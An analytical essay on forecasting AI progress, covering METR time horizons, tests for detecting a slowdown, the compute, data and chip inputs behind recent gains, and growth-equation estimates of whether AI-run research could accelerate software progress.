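Later models clearly exceeded the implied ceiling. After correcting its fitting method in March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Part of the difference comes from the new task set, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the 200-minute ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over 5 hours, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6. The lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is also above this adjusted ceiling.

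The model with separate base and reasoning abilities did better because it allowed for growth until mid-2026, but AI models soon exceeded the projection it shared with METR's original trend. If horizons double every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025, they reach about 6 hours by July 2026, and Mythos Preview was already past that in March. METR's older tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so they cannot show whether growth flattened after July. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). That index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and an average over a year could hide a change in its last few months.

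Alexander agrees that growth must end eventually, but would rather predict when by understanding what drives the trend. Without that understanding, he suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Counting from 2019, he gets a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends in less than two.

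The rule is very sensitive to the starting date. The faster trend that began with o1 in September 2024 was 2.2 years old in December 2026, so the same formula gives a 48% chance that it ends within two years. The rule is a useful reply to someone who expects an immediate plateau but gives no reason, but it is too crude for forecasting.

The narrower claim by Ge and colleagues, that a good fit to past horizons does not prove exponential growth will continue, has held up. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four fitted about equally well: exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and growth that levels off. The exponential version reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, and one of the faster versions in November 2027. The version that levels off almost never reaches one month.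 Later models have exceeded a ceiling of a few hours, but a ceiling of a few weeks would still be consistent with all of METR's measurements.

### How much one release can tell

Suppose someone wants to know whether the doubling time has lengthened from 4 months to 7. The two rates imply the following growth in the time horizon:

| Months from now | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at a 4-month doubling time | 8-fold | 23-fold | 64-fold |
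| Growth at a 7-month doubling time | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold | 10.8-fold |
| Ratio between the two | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

After a year, the forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the top of the range was more than four times the bottom. The forecasts take about 20 months to differ by that much.

If a model has a 10-hour horizon today, its successor in a year would reach 80 hours at the faster rate and 33 hours at the slower one. A measured value of 50 hours, with an interval from 25 to 100, would be compatible with both. A single disappointing or spectacular model is therefore weak evidence about the trend.

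More models help, but less than they would if the errors in their estimates were independent. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks distorts many estimates at once. METR notes that sharing tasks also makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual estimates.

The choice of analysis can also change estimates for the newest models more than for older ones. When METR (2026) checked its own methods, it found that using only its unpublished tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most models changed by 5–10%. At a 131-day doubling time, that drop equals about three months of progress.

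In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks. Most of the reasonable alternative methods METR tried also lowered the newest 50% horizons, though generally within the published intervals. Anyone who changes the method between two measurements could mistake such a drop for a slowdown.

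### A procedure for detecting a slowdown

The first step is to set the rule before the new results arrive. The rule should state the quantity, period, threshold and expected rate, as any testable claim must, along with the starting date of the trend, the models that count and the curves to compare. The starting date makes a large difference. METR's doubling time is 131 days on data since 2023 but 89 days on data since 2024. Someone who quoted the shorter figure last year and the longer one this year would report a slowdown that came entirely from the change in starting date.

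The choice of models can also change the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could look like a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos. Including the company's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. Either set can be reasonable, as long as the trend and the new results use the same one.

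The next step is to predict results that were not used in the fit. In Epoch AI's data, a straight line fitted to the seven record scores from June 2025 to March 2026 rises by 14.5 points a year. It gives 159.7 for 23 April 2026 and 161.6 for 9 June. The new records on those days were 161.7 and 162.5, slightly above the line, so this test shows no slowdown up to June. The test is not fully independent of the fit, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new results can slightly change old ones.

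The result would have been different one day earlier. On 22 April the best score was 158.6, about a point below the line, and the next day GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to two points above. Comparing averages over several months makes the result less sensitive to the exact date, as does Epoch AI's method of drawing a straight line between successive records to give every day a score.

Changes in how often companies release models can also look like changes in the rate of progress. If a developer's best internal model improves by 12 points a year and the developer releases one model a year, its best public model is on average six months old, or 6 points behind. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the average public score by 5.5 points once, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. Switching back looks like a slowdown.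 Epoch AI checked for this effect by repeating its analysis with daily scores and with only the main numbered models, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

The test must also run long enough to detect a slowdown. Epoch AI's forecast for the end of 2026 has a lower limit 3.7 points below its central value. If progress halved from 14 points a year to 7, the best score would take more than six months to fall that far behind the trend. A shorter test would usually miss the slowdown, so a score still within the forecast interval after three months is not evidence that progress has not slowed.

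Finally, several measures should show the slowdown. Suppose each of four independent measures has a 5% chance of falling below its lower limit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 19%, but the chance that at least two do is 1.4%. Real measures share benchmarks and weaknesses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The evidence is strongest when the measures cover different kinds of work, such as short mathematical problems and long projects that people have to judge.

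Testing for a slowdown also requires comparing each measure with its own past. Naam reports that, in OpenAI's internal work, the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark had implied. This is good evidence against applying the benchmark's growth rate to ordinary work, but it would be evidence of a slowdown only if the internal measure had grown faster before June.

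## Finding which causes of progress can continue

A trend test shows whether progress has slowed. To predict what comes next, we also need to know which inputs produced the gains and whether those inputs can keep growing. Suppose a developer's best score rises by 12 points in a year, with 4 points from a larger training run, 6 from letting the model think for longer and 2 from better algorithms. If the developer can't afford to lengthen the thinking again, next year's gain will be 6 points unless the other inputs contribute more. The 6 points from longer thinking were a one-off gain, meaning an improvement from a change that can't be repeated at the same rate.

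### Computing power for training

Most training compute has gone into pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Larger models trained on more text predict better, and other abilities improve along with prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. This growth comes from spending on training, which has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar, which has risen about 1.5-fold a year.

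Some of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year and should reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

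In 2025 pretraining seemed to have stalled. Each earlier GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) gave two temporary reasons. A training run that continued the trend would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and developers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If that was right, pretraining would scale up again once there were more data centres.

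Evidence that it has picked up came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of the company's models. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the actual next token, so lower values mean better predictions.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Model that began producing major mathematical results | Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities |
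|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Typical probability given to the right token | 37% | 40% | 47% | 50–51% |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

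Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the flat period. The change would not explain the later fall if the recent models all cut text the same way. Microsoft has since reported a similar value (0.819) for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data.

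### Longer thinking and reinforcement learning

Perplexity doesn't measure most of the improvement from reasoning models, because writing out intermediate steps doesn't improve a model's perplexity score. Ord had tried to separate the causes of that improvement a year earlier, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). "Inference" means running a finished model, and inference-scaling means using more compute for each answer.

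Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then drew a line through them to estimate what it would have scored if it had written only as much as the older model. Any lead at that length came from reinforcement learning alone, and the rest of its lead came from writing up to 30 times as much.

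| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The division matters because a developer pays for training once but for thinking with every answer. The two causes aren't independent, since reinforcement learning also taught the model to use the extra tokens well. The division is also based on only one pair of models from one company. But the perplexity of OpenAI's models stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which fits Ord's view that pretraining added little in those years.

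Developers could instead try scaling up reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns. Raising a score from 20% to 80% typically took 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improved scores about as much as a 3-fold increase in thinking.

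That was still a bargain at first, because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If pretraining costs 100 units, the total changes like this:

| Reinforcement learning (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute (units) | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Rise in the total from the last 10-fold increase | – | 1.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 9.2-fold |

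The first 10-fold increase raises the total by 9%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5 for about the same benefit. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the middle column by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps "another jump or two" before further gains from this source required a large increase in the total.

### The slowdown that analysts expected for 2026

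Ord's work helped persuade many analysts that progress would slow. Wiblin, of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that over 2025 forecasters on the site Metaculus pushed back their estimate for the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence from July 2031 to November 2033. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute spending.

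In February, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenged both parts of Ord's case. The charts he used had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods had probably raised the returns since. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls over time. To answer about 27% of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the cheaper models' abilities.

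A second reply is that using more compute to complete larger tasks doesn't by itself count as longer thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts it as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI completes a one-hour task for $5. If next year's model completes a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times the compute but still costs 5% of what the person would, so the developer can repeat that gain. If the ten-hour task instead costs $500, the AI costs 50% of what the person would, and one more doubling of that percentage would make it as expensive as the person.

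Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, but illustrated the argument with invented data. Some agents working at the edge of their abilities already cost about as much per hour as a software engineer, which Wiblin gives as a reason for doubt. Anyone with the cost records could check whether the cost of a run doubles faster than the time horizon does.

AI progress did not slow as expected. Epoch AI's index kept rising by about 14 points a year at least until June, and time horizons grew beyond what METR's tasks could measure. In February, Wiblin explained the continued progress as the compounded effect of many small improvements, such as better-selected data and more efficient reinforcement learning. OpenAI's perplexity figures indicate that pretraining was also improving again. Ord's accounting for the first reasoning models may well be right, but the forecast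 that others built on it failed because it left out inputs that could take over as sources of progress. His estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning remains untested because companies don't publish how much of it they use.

### The supply of text

Pretraining also needs text, and the supply of text grows far more slowly than companies' computing capacity. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI projection that put the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The date depends mostly on growth rates. Under a common rule of thumb, the best amount of data rises with the square root of training compute, so if compute grows 5-fold a year, data should grow about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 30 trillion tokens this year would need all 300 trillion in just under three years.

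One reply is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. Epoch AI describes training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a strong model's written reasoning. This passes on abilities the strong model already has, but imitation alone doesn't teach the strongest model anything new.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can go further, because the model produces its own training material and the check supplies information it did not have. But the model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. It therefore avoids the shortage of text but needs more chips.

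The gain from training models on problems also depends on being able to check their answers easily. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models good at messier tasks, such as organising an event. Wiblin reports that this mostly did not happen in 2025, and that companies had to train on such tasks directly. A developer can repeat the gain in each new field, but has to build new problems and checks each time.

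The fall in perplexity in 2026 suggests that a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving models. This evidence is limited because OpenAI measured perplexity on its internal code, and a model could become much better at predicting code while its improvement on other text slowed.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic improvements let a developer get the same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same compute. How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls gives a rough estimate of their pace. If that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year and chips account for a factor of 1.5, better models and software account for the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 7. Changes in companies' profit margins could distort this estimate.

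Most individual tricks give a one-time gain. A developer that stops its model from repeating itself saves those tokens for good, but can't save them a second time. Epoch AI also expects that models below a certain size can't be generally capable, however well a developer trains them. Continued progress therefore depends on a steady supply of new ideas. Whether research can keep up that supply as ideas get harder to find depends on the returns to research effort.

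### Chips, power and money

AI grew quickly partly because it could use resources that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists factories that could switch to AI chips, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has risen 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

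A new chip design can hide such a slowdown for a while. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from Nvidia's newer chips, whose memory and connections suit long agent tasks. By Epoch AI's calculation, one GB300 chip can do 8 times as much of this work as the older H200, although in a test with one model it reached only about half the calculated rate. The next chip, the VR200, should do about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. The jump eased the shortage of chips for long thinking, but another like it is unlikely next year.

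The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow 4-fold a year while the world total grows 3-fold, their share rises as follows:

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
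|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

During the sixth year, the two companies would reach the point where they could no longer gain share of the world's compute, and they would reach it sooner if rivals kept a large share. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the world's, so its doubling time would lengthen from 6 months to about 7.6 months, a slowdown but still far from a stall.

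To keep growing 4-fold a year, they would need the whole industry to speed up. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. With chips improving 1.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

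Power and construction are nearer limits. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 in 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) estimates that all the world's AI chips needed about that much power in January 2026. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies are already deciding much of the supply for 2028. In a sign of strain, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, though it usually falls by about 30% a year.

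### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's internal capability index had jumped by the time the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic calculated that the index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Either a larger model had brought future gains forward or a faster trend had begun.

The two can look identical at first. Suppose a developer's training compute normally grows 5-fold a year, which adds 10 points. The developer then saves up chips for one run 25 times larger than the last, and must wait afterwards for supply to catch up.

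| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Gains brought forward | 100 | 120 | 120 | 130 |
| Faster trend | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

In year 1 nobody could tell the second row from the third. Only later models can separate them.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd considered four explanations for the apparent acceleration: a fluke or Anthropic catching up with rivals, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with tasks of any length, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, although a company short of chips might also charge more. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers. It interviewed them to confirm this but kept the details secret.

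The size of the jump depended on the test. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly about exploiting software flaws, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* says some cybersecurity results are compatible with the model being either exactly on trend or several months ahead. Todd had suggested watching whether METR's 80% time horizon reached 6 hours, which would mean six months of progress in two months. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, but *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that METR tested an early version, probably weaker than the one Anthropic launched.

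Results from later models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, a cheaper model that Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, was only 1 point above the index's old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This supports the idea that size explained much of the jump. Epoch AI's broader public index also shows no clear break that spring.

On Anthropic's own index, however, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The old trend was 13.6 points a year. At the faster pace, a year adds about 12 points beyond that, twice Mythos Preview's lead, so later models must have contributed too. At the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5 times, the extra is about 7 points, and Mythos Preview's jump could explain nearly all of it. Most likely, a larger model brought some gains forward and progress on coding-heavy measures stayed faster afterwards.

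### Slowdowns by choice

A curve can also flatten because people decide to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs in response to growing capabilities, including in cybersecurity. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. If every developer stopped at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a chart of the best models would level off there even if better models were possible.

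Laws that limit the pace of development and local votes that block data centres would have the same effect. Withholding a finished model only makes progress look flat to the public. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities.

We can tell a chosen slowdown from a technical one by comparing the gain with the growth of the input. Suppose two laboratories used to gain 10 points from each 5-fold increase in compute, and both gained only 2.5 points this year. The first increased its compute 5-fold, so its returns have fallen by three-quarters. The second increased its compute 1.5-fold, which is about a quarter of a 5-fold step on a logarithmic scale, so its returns are unchanged. Its faster progress could resume if it bought more chips. The stated reason for a slowdown is weaker evidence than these figures, because a company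 short of chips or money might prefer to call its slowdown a safety measure.

### A checklist for repeatable and one-off gains

The questions below apply to one input at a time. A forecast has to consider every input, because the end of a one-off gain from one input slows overall progress only if no other input makes up for it.

| Question | Suggests a repeatable gain | Suggests a one-off gain |
|---|---|---|
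| How large is the input within the total budget? | It was already large and grows with the budget | It started near zero and now rivals the other costs |
| How does the AI's cost compare with a person's for the same task? | The ratio stays level as tasks get longer | The ratio climbs towards 100% |
| Where does the extra supply come from? | New factories, power stations or sources of data | Idle stock, or a larger share of what others were using |
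| How big is the next planned step? | About as big as the last | Much smaller, as with the chips after the GB300 |
| What do the next models show? | They keep pulling away from the old trend | They fall back to it |
| If the gain has shrunk, did the input keep growing? | No, and each doubling still buys as much as before | Yes, and each doubling now buys less |

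## Calculating whether AI can outpace harder problems

If each new idea takes more research effort than the last, progress slows unless the effort grows too. In AI, a new idea can also add to the research effort, because it makes AI systems better at research or cheaper to use for it. Economists have an equation for comparing the two effects, and decades of data on how quickly research gets harder.

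### How fast research gets harder

The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working to increase it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by a typical researcher's wage, so spending on equipment also raises the count.

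Bloom and colleagues' main example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant.

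What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* collects similar results from elsewhere. Corn and soybean yields kept growing at about the same rate while research effort rose at least sixfold. In computer vision, a tenfold increase in researchers produced no visible speed-up in progress. Studies of German and Chinese companies also found falling research productivity, with the steepest fall in China. Some exceptions have lasted decades. Cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods without extra research effort, and some medical research became more productive until about 1990.

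### The dispute over what counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the result depends on the unit used to measure progress. If an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues used percentage growth for chips but extra years of life for medicine.

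They illustrate the problem with made-up wheat yields. Over 40 years, yield growth falls from 3% a year to 2%, while the number of researchers stays the same. Research productivity measured by percentage growth has fallen by a third. But the harvest is now larger, so 2% growth adds 5.4 bushels per acre each year, up from 3. Productivity measured in bushels has therefore risen by 80%.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper is about exponential growth, which produced the long rise in living standards. They added that if some fields get only linear growth from exponentially rising effort, that supports their conclusion. For AI software, percentages are the sensible measure. A method that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many, so the relevant quantity is the number of doublings.

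A second objection is that the count of researchers can rise while their talent declines. Suppose ten outstanding chip designers leave for software companies, and the chip industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary engineers at a fifth of the pay. Spending rises 20-fold, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would count this as 20 times as much research effort. Guzey and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the chip industry, but they have no solid data on how far its talent declined.

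The newest challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), linked patents to almost every US company with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. At the start, a company that raised its R&D spending by 10% went on to get about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 it got 4.8% more. The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents don't explain declined.

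The two accounts lead to different expectations of AI. As Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if Bloom and colleagues are right, a vast number of AI researchers could be what the economy needs. If regulation, weak competition or something else is holding growth back, more ideas might not help much. Patents are a poor guide for AI software itself, because they cover only some ideas and developers keep many methods secret.

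### The growth equation

The standard model links the growth of technology to research effort:

Ȧ/A = θS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software, it can stand for how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. Ȧ is the increase in A per year, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of A. S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

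For growth to stay steady, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If S grows at the rate g_S and A at the rate g, this means λg_S = βg, so

g = λg_S/β.

With λ = 1, β = 2 and research effort growing 6% a year, technology grows 3% a year. If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model drives it, but it lasts only while something outside the model, such as a growing population, keeps adding researchers.

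The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With steady growth, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort, so we can estimate it from history. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times and research effort doubled 4.2 times, which gives an r of 4.8. For the US economy, growth of 2% a year and a doubling of effort every 13 years give an r of about 0.4. Research got harder in both cases, even though r was much higher for chips.

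### When AI supplies the researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once AI does a large part of research, S depends on the number of chips and on A, the amount of work each chip can do.

In the simplest case, AI does all of the research and the number of chips is fixed. S is then proportional to A, so S = cA for some constant c, and the equation becomes

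Ȧ/A = θc^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take these times:

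| λ − β | Fifth doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| −0.2 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 242 |

When λ − β is 0.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 93 months, which no real system could achieve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden therefore include the distance to the limits of software in their model, along with AI's initial speed-up of research.

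With λ − β at −0.2, growth slows to a quarter of its original rate over ten doublings, but the software still ends up 1,024 times as efficient. Weak returns cause a long, gradual slowdown, though very weak returns would look more like a stall. With λ = 1 and the US economy's r of 0.4, for example, the second doubling would take almost three years and the third about eight.

Progress can also stay fast with r below 1 if the number of chips keeps growing. If the number of chips running AI researchers grows at the rate g_C, steady growth requires λ(g_C + g) = βg, so software efficiency grows at the rate g = λg_C/(β − λ). With λ = 1, β = 1.2 and chips growing 10% a year, software efficiency grows 50% a year. If people did the research and their number grew 10% a year, software efficiency would grow only 8% a year.

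### Estimates of r for AI software

To estimate r for AI software, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate, and their estimates of r run from 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill estimate r separately for computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The lowest estimate, from a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, is for computer chess. The last row below shows what each central estimate would mean if the first doubling took a year and λ were 1.

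| | Computer chess | Computer vision | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of r | 0.83 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Range | 0.53–1.12 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Years for ten doublings | 20.6 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. For computer vision, Davidson and Houlden give a similar central value of 1.2, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 is much wider. The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both rely heavily on the same earlier estimates.

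Estimates of r can differ by a factor of four depending on which researchers are counted. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 9 months. The staff of leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months, which gives an r of about 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows only about 23% a year, doubling in 40 months, which gives an r of about 4.4. Leading companies probably produce most of the important improvements, which favours the lower figure. But they also use ideas from outside, so counting only their staff may overstate how fast the relevant research effort has grown.

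Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a developer could give similar research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, then compare what they discover.

### Whether experiments limit the speed-up

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, extra researchers may have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power limits output no matter how many researchers are added. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless computing power grows too.

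Economists often describe this with the formula

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The ½s give the two inputs equal weight. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times C. If L and C both start at 1 and only labour increases, research speeds up by these factors:

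| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. The article also quotes Epoch AI, which argued that if researchers and computing power are complementary, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity.

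Whitfill and Wu later tried to estimate this elasticity. When they counted all research computing power as the input, they got 2.58, which means no ceiling. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they got −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A true elasticity can't be negative, so this result is effectively zero. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models.

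Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This answers the objection if researchers can learn from models of a fixed ability. The reply is much weaker if they have to test ideas on the largest models they can train, because each test uses most of their chips however efficient the software is.

Another reply is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which would be surprising if the elasticity were low. This reply is also weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs grew along with companies' total computing power, so the number of such experiments a company could run changed far less. AI researchers could also put more effort into choosing and designing each experiment, but no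 one has measured how much that would help.

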